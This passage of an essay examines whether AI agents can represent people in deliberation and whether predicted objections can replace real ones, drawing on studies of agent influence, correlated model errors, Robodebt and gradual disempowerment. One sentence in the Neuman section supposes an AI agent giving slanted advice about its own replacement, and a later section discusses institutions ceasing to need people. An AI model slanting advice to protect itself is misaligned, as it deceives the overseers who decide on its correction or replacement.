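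Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure comes from a questionnaire after each procedure. Representatives closed a little over half of the satisfaction gap on the ten-point scale in the table, and about 40 per cent on ratings that participants gave during the procedures. The remaining difference in fairness between representatives and direct discussion could be due to chance.

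"Direct discussion" here meant talking to machines. When participants considered a discussion with other humans instead, they split evenly between taking part themselves and having an AI represent them. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their judgements of accuracy explained almost none of the satisfaction gap. Some disliked having no part in the discussion after the interview, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

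### Which agents had more influence

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They measured each agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its person wanted. For example, if the person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent across four priorities and the group chose 25 per cent for each, the differences add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 80.

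Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages, and when they spoke later in each round. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least.

In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, every ten extra words per message improved the match by 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points. Having an agent in the discussion at all improved the match by 6.2 points, compared with the budgets of groups in which the person had no agent.

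This is a problem for detecting errors, because an agent does not make a complaint better founded by repeating it at greater length. A confident user who tells her agent to concede nothing could crowd out someone with a more serious grievance. These agents already had one message each per round, and designers could also give them all the same word limit, but equalising stubbornness would be harder. Of the human participants, 80 per cent were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

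### Agreement at the first opportunity

In an earlier test, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. The Policy Writer could end each discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth. It ended all 1,000 discussions after the fifth round because the agents had already agreed.

The simulated people gave their own group's rules an average of 4.65 out of 5 for representing their views, and gave 3.97 to rules from a discussion in which they had no agent. The rules may have been sensible, and a list of up to ten has room for most people's favourite. But if agents accept almost any reasonable draft, we learn little from their acceptance about whether the draft is wrong, just as the council in the invented example learned little from tenants who were afraid to complain.

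Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because dividing a fixed sum forces people to disagree. The budgets produced more conflict, but only over priorities the researchers had chosen. On AI and the economy, the choices were growth, protecting human jobs, taxing AI companies and a universal basic income. A worker who missed the companionship of a lost job could mention it in the interview but couldn't allocate any of the budget to it.

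### What happened on Habermolt

Habermolt's users could raise their own subjects, and by May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions. Low and colleagues found that opinions the AI wrote from memory alone were more alike than those it wrote after an interview on the topic. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the model's usual answer was replacing what the user had said.

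Combining opinions can remove more detail. Low and colleagues found that statements close to what all the agents shared tended to be vague. Elsabeth's complaint about door buttons might be reduced to a general commitment to accessible buildings. Unusual views are especially likely to be lost. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined AI summaries of 1,000 opinions at a time, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites that study as showing that such summaries systematically underrepresent minority views.

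Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting the notes did not change the agent's earlier contributions, so if an agent had misrepresented Elsabeth in ten discussions, she would have to find and fix ten opinions.

### Feeling well represented

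People are not very good at noticing when an agent represents them badly. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain help design agents to represent them on home energy. Most came to feel that their agents represented them well. But when the people and their agents answered the same questions separately, the match was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's. Fell argues that helping to design an agent can make people trust it too much.

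The sample was tiny, but a market experiment suggests the same thing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees without checking back with them. Some agents used a weaker model, which sold the same items for $3.64 less on average. One broken bicycle sold for $38 with the weaker model and $65 with the stronger one. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

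*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty when people chose whether to delegate to an agent that followed their written instructions or one that had learned from their choices. When one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing. High ratings for an AI representative are therefore weak evidence that it has passed on what matters.

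### Decisions about resuscitation

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) reports on four workshops in Singapore about what people might trust an agent to do for them in medical decisions. The 15 participants, all aged 40 or over, told an agent about their values and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life. For each one, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw what the agent recommended for them.

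Participants said they agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7 per cent, but nine of those 65 were the opposite of what they had just chosen. The agent matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or 75 per cent. That level of accuracy may still be useful, since Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes about a third of the time.

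The nine reversals could mean that the agent helped people understand their own values, or that it talked them out of sound decisions. One woman said she did not know how to speak for herself, but the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". This resembles what Carmita Wood gained from the term "sexual harassment". Another participant found the agent too agreeable and wanted it to challenge him.

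Participants imagined that such an agent could help them work out their preferences, let them rehearse hard decisions, or defend their wishes when relatives disagreed. Some would let it act as a proxy if a human approved its decisions. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. An agent could have repeated her wish. Another man thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to a machine. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that defends a patient's stated wishes and leaves the decision to people.

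### Objections that people have not yet formed

The mother in Singapore had already said what she wanted, but Wood could tell the unemployment office only that her reasons for leaving were "personal". An agent that faithfully repeated this would not have helped her. Anthis and colleagues told their agents never to attribute to people views they had not expressed. This protects users from invented opinions, but it also leaves an agent with little to pass on until the person can describe the problem.

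Wood found the words by listening to other women. When agents hold a discussion for their users, the agents receive the other people's accounts and the users may never hear them. In the DeepMind experiment, participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, and people can change their minds without becoming better informed. But Low and colleagues also worry that people who delegate miss the part of a discussion that might change their views.

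AI can instead help people hear one another. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of work, then let participants explore other people's stories, including recordings of their voices. In an experiment with 181 people, this increased trust, understanding and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even though every participant encountered decisions they had opposed. Such a system might help someone like Wood discover that others share her problem. It might also make people more willing to accept a decision that wrongs them, and we can't tell from legitimacy ratings which has happened.

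A better test would start with a harm that researchers had already confirmed from other evidence, such as pay records. Agents that hadn't been told about the harm would interview the people affected, and the researchers would count how often the interviews revealed it. Agents would probably do better on this test if they asked about work and pay as well as satisfaction, as a labour inspector could have done with Jayamma.

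## If AI could predict objections well, would real ones still be needed?

Current models predict objections inconsistently, but they may improve. Suppose a future model could predict, for any building plan at Elsabeth's college, which objections each affected group would make and how many people would make them. The college would learn about the missing door buttons before construction began, and Elsabeth would never have to discover the problem by waiting at a door. It is not obvious what the college would lose if it then stopped asking its students.

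### The case for a "view from everywhere"

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument for using AI in this way. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people imagine choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, gender, talents or religion, so that nobody can favour principles that suit them. Critics have long doubted that people can do this. A rich man who pretends not to know he is rich has still lived a rich man's life, and a woman who sets aside her race may also set aside what racism has taught her.

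Neuman suggests that a language model might reach impartiality by accumulating identities, whereas Rawls tried to reach it by removing them. The model has learned from text by and about workers and employers, believers and atheists, but it has no wages to lose and no taxes to pay. Neuman calls the possible result a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's detached "view from nowhere".

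A model would have practical advantages too. It could examine thousands of proposals overnight, whereas few people have time to comment on one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers hope to use simulated people to study small minorities, or to ask longer questionnaires, since a simulation doesn't get tired. Fear of eviction by the council would not stop a simulated tenant from complaining. A model can also argue for infants, animals and future people, who cannot object for themselves.

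The advantages for frightened and voiceless groups depend on what people have already written. If tenants are too afraid to complain anywhere, a model has little to learn from. A model trained on the medical literature of 1980 would probably have predicted that newborns feel little pain.

Neuman treats the view from everywhere as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test it. A researcher could describe the income, health and opportunities of three invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and ask a model to choose between policies for them. If the model chose differently when the same groups had familiar names, such as Black and white, it would be responding to associations with the names rather than to a principle of justice. Neuman reports no results from these tests.

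Even a model that represented everyone perfectly would need a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's, and its accuracy would not determine which rule to use. Suppose a policy gives 99 people a benefit of one unit each and takes 50 units from one person. The economist John Harsanyi judged policies from the position of someone who has an equal chance of being anyone affected and wants the best average result. That person would accept this policy, because the average gain is 0.49 units. Rawls gave priority to the worst off, so he would object to leaving one person so much worse off for small gains to everyone else.

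Neuman also argues that policymakers might use simulated groups to anticipate objections, but that a government cannot fulfil its duty to consult a community "by asking a model what that community would say". Neuman calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism", and wants affected people to be able to correct how a model represents them.

### Where a model speaks from

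Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, reply to Neuman that a model's answers reflect a particular point of view. The model's developers choose the training text, paid raters judge its answers, a company writes rules for its behaviour, and the business that deploys it adds further instructions. Each step can leave people out. For example, a filter meant to remove harmful material from C4, a large collection of web text, also removed LGBTQ text and text in African American English. A model trained on the filtered text would learn less about how those people describe their own lives, even if nobody intended that.

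Murray-Rust and colleagues repeat a story from Patricia Hill Collins in which a child sees a statue of a man whipping a lion. The child protests that everybody knows a man can't do that, and the mother answers that a man made the statue.

Standpoint theorists have mostly asked why people believe marginalized speakers too little, whereas Murray-Rust and colleagues ask why people believe language models too much. They point to the models' conversational style, the apparent objectivity of machines and the standing of the companies that sell the models. A building committee might accept a model's list of objections wheelchair users would raise, even though it would challenge the same list from a consultant who had never used a wheelchair.

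Neuman concedes much of this, writing in the same paper that models reflect selected text and their developers' choices, and that an AI agent with lasting goals could become an interested party. An agent that helped run a government department, for instance, might give slanted advice about its own replacement. The remaining disagreement is about whether very broad training can make up for selective training. It probably can't by itself, because more text from the same sources would have the same gaps. But a model with a position can still be useful. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, builds language models from material that the Māori community governs, and their users at least know whose outlook they are getting.

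A model's default outlook would also matter less if its predictions were accurate. The college could ask the model what wheelchair users would say and get the right answer. But someone would have to think to ask about each group, and night workers might never come up because few people think of them as a group.

Better AI prediction could weaken three of the five remaining arguments for real objections, those about new harms, checking and shared errors, because they concern information. It could not weaken the other two, about standing and force, because they concern what people do when they object.

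### Harms that nobody has described yet

Language models learn from existing text, so they can easily miss a harm that nobody has written about. When the Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999, no subpostmaster had yet described the false shortfalls it would produce.

People may also lack the words for a harm they already suffer. A model that perfectly predicted what Carmita Wood or Jayamma would say about her job would have helped neither of them. To help, it would have had to predict what each would say after comparing her experience with other people's.

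Simulated discussions do not yet seem to work in this way. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents the profiles of invented Koreans and had them debate a policy for three rounds, with three agents starting on each side. Across six models, between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed their position. The researchers then repeated the debate, but let each agent see only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the first run, so most of the movement had little to do with what other agents contributed, unlike the change in Lin Farley's group.

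With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the discussions nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons the agents gave, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues therefore think such simulations could help find arguments, even though the agents represented the Korean public poorly.

Yet models often return to the most familiar ideas, even on subjects with plenty of training text. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. When asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named about 6 per cent of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. A college that repeatedly asked a model about accessibility might similarly hear mostly about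 ramps.

A defender of AI can fairly reply that new concepts often combine old ones, and a model can combine ideas too. People had complained about unwanted touching and about lewd remarks before Farley's group proposed a single name for them. Kirsten and colleagues also recovered some of the missing variety with stronger prompting, although a substantial gap remained. A model can also work from new facts as well as old text. It might spot the missing door buttons on a floor plan, or find a fault in Horizon from its technical records before any subpostmaster lost her savings.

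This reply could eventually cover many harms, but it works less well for harms that leave no record. The men who banned firewood collection could have given a model maps of the forest and counts of the trees, but not a record of the extra hours women spent walking, unless somebody had asked the women or followed them.

### Checking a prediction

We have supposed that the model is accurate, but the college would need to check this, most obviously by comparing its predictions with what people actually say. Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match in the past cannot guarantee that a model is free of systematic errors on a new question. They cite a comparison with 156 earlier studies of people, in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where the human studies had found none. A model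 with the same fault would predict objections that nobody has.

The best reply is that checking may require only a small number of people. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses a sample of human answers to correct a larger set of simulated ones. Suppose a council has 5,000 tenants, and a model predicts that 20 per cent of them will object to a new repair charge. The council then asks 200 tenants chosen at random. The model predicted that 19 per cent of these 200 would object, but 31 per cent do. Its prediction for them was 12 points too low, so the council adds 12 points to the overall prediction:

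20 + (31 − 19) = 32 per cent

This estimate is more precise than one from the 200 answers alone if the model predicts well which tenants will object. Otherwise, the council gains little. The method also assumes that the 200 tenants are a fair sample and that they answer honestly, which frightened tenants may not do.

Real answers can improve a prediction as well as test it. Bang and colleagues found that the best model's estimates for a series of weekly American polls were as accurate as a random sample of about 31 people. Combining it with twelve other models raised the equivalent sample size to about 33. Showing it real results from three other questions in the same poll raised that number to 38 or 39, and showing it half the poll raised the number to about 50. For 44 questions that pollsters had repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was as accurate as a sample of 286 people,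 while the models without it matched samples of between 18 and 86.

As models improve, organisations should be able to ask fewer people, but they cannot safely stop asking altogether. A council that replaced its complaints office with a model would lose the evidence it needed to notice when the model's predictions became outdated. It might then take the lack of contrary evidence as a sign that all was well.

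### When everyone makes the same mistake

A decision-maker might hope to check one model against another. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

In the earlier example of the housing council, an objection was six times as likely if a policy was wrong, and one objection raised the chance that it was wrong to 40 per cent. That is the same as odds of 2 to 3. A second objection that is independent of the first and just as telling multiplies these odds by six:

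(2 / 3) × 6 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80 per cent chance that the policy is wrong. But a copy of the first objection would have appeared whether or not the policy was wrong, so it leaves the chance at 40 per cent.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose the objections come from two AI models, and the second sometimes repeats the first model's answer and otherwise judges independently:

| How often the second model repeats the first | Chance that the policy is wrong after both object |
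|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| A quarter of the time | 59% |
| Half of the time | 49% |
| Three-quarters of the time | 44% |
| Always | 40% |

Repeating the first answer only a quarter of the time removes about half of what the second objection would have added.

Current models overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

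9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine models therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best model alone. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only as much information as about 2.6 independent ones.

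Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about whether particular events would happen. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These models are old, but newer models' errors may be no less correlated, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors.

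One reply is that people share errors too. On three sets of questions, Kohli estimated that the human annotators' answers were worth between 4 and 6 independent votes, which is better than the models but far from complete independence. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT followed much the same pattern across subjects as the models' errors, which suggests that the models may have learned some of them from people. That comparison covered only five subjects, so it is weak evidence, but it fits what we know about adaptive preferences, since a whole community can learn to accept the same bad arrangement.

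Better models make fewer errors, so they have fewer in common, and developers might also make models more independent by training them on different material. But if most governments came to rely on a few similar models, any remaining error would occur in many places at once, and comparing the models would not reveal it.

Affected people are a valuable check because their evidence often comes from a different source. The subpostmasters' complaints, for example, did not depend on Horizon's figures or on one another, so together they gave far more information than the same number of reports from one accounting system would have.

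### The standing to make a claim

Even if the models were accurate and made no errors in common, a prediction that someone will object would still differ from an objection. When Elsabeth complains, she asks the college to do something and expects an answer. People have standing when others owe them such an answer. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) criticises AI systems for treating "public action as behavior". A forecaster treats a protest march as an event that may or may not happen, but the marchers are making a demand.

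Someone who makes a demand can also withdraw it, bargain over it or accept an apology. The women in the forest villages might have agreed to collect only fallen branches if the groups lifted the ban. A model could predict that they would accept this bargain, but its prediction would not commit them to it. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient would consent to an operation still has to ask. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that people can hold a model's developers and users to account for what it says, but not the model itself.

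Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, shows why standing matters. From 2016 it estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their income over longer periods, and demanded repayment when the estimates suggested they had been overpaid. Someone who worked for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half could receive a bill. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the system treated its own figures as correct and made it practically impossible for poor people to challenge them, until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission.

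This account leaves out the courts. In 2019, before the commission existed, a recipient called Deanna Amato sued, and the government conceded that her debt was not lawful. The government could not ignore her lawsuit. An accurate model might have predicted that people like Amato would object, but the government could have ignored that prediction, as it had ignored thousands of complaints.

People often speak through others, such as lawyers and guardians. If Elsabeth authorises an AI agent to complain for her, it seems the college should answer the complaint, but it owes that answer to Elsabeth rather than to the agent. A simulation of "a wheelchair user" does not speak for any particular person, so there is nobody to whom the college could owe an answer.

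A more radical reply is that standing matters only as a means to good decisions. If predictions reliably led to good policies, few people would need to sue or complain. This may convince people who value democracy purely for its results, but not those who think people are owed a say in the rules they live under. Better AI cannot settle the dispute, because the dispute is about what people owe one another.

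The argument from standing also does not depend on the claim that harmed people are good at noticing wrongs. Amato would have been entitled to an answer even if she had misunderstood her debt. Someone who rejected standpoint theory could still accept that a government must consult people and not merely predict what they would say.

### Objections that institutions cannot afford to ignore

Some objections have an effect even when nobody in power cares about them, as when the village women kept gathering firewood despite the ban. Similarly, if bus drivers strike over unsafe shifts, the city learns about the shifts and also loses its bus service. Once self-driving buses replace the drivers, a protest by the remaining staff may convey the same information, but the city can keep the buses running without them.

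Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger on a much larger scale in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments have needed people to pay taxes, do administrative work and serve in armies, and companies have needed workers and customers. This dependence has given institutions a reason to treat people tolerably, in addition to any legal duty or goodwill.

If AI systems can do more of this work at lower cost, competition will push companies and governments to use them. As institutions need people less, they also have less reason to respond to them. This can happen even if each replacement is sensible and no AI system rebels or seeks power. The changes can also reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a stronger reason to please those companies than to please unemployed citizens, and may then pass laws that speed up the replacement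 of workers.

Accurate prediction would not restore the lost pressure and might make matters worse. A government that knew who would protest could fix the problem, but it could also make small concessions to the few people able to cause trouble, or arrest the organisers in advance.

History suggests that dependence is not enough to make institutions listen. Slaveholders depended completely on enslaved people's work and answered their resistance with violence. Dependence is not always necessary either, since many countries protect infants, whose work nobody needs. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' framework assumes today's institutions already respond to people well enough for errors to be corrected. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for saying too little about the social mechanisms they rely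 on. These objections make the size of the danger uncertain. But a group that institutions already ignore would be in an even weaker position if it could no longer strike or refuse to cooperate.

AI representatives could give people some of this power back. The post *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by a contributor to the original paper, says they would help a little, but predicts that companies and states will have stronger ones. A tenant's cheap agent might face a landlord's far more capable one. The landlord's agents could also follow one plan, while the tenants' agents would serve people who want different things.

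A commenter replies that agents whose users share values could coordinate much better than people do now, and might, for example, organise a rent strike in an afternoon. This is a real advantage, but a rent strike puts pressure on a landlord only if he needs the rent.

The post concludes that people also need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. Laws can require institutions to answer objections they could otherwise ignore. American agencies, for example, must consider public comments before they make a rule final. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such laws will be easier to win and enforce while governments still need people's cooperation.
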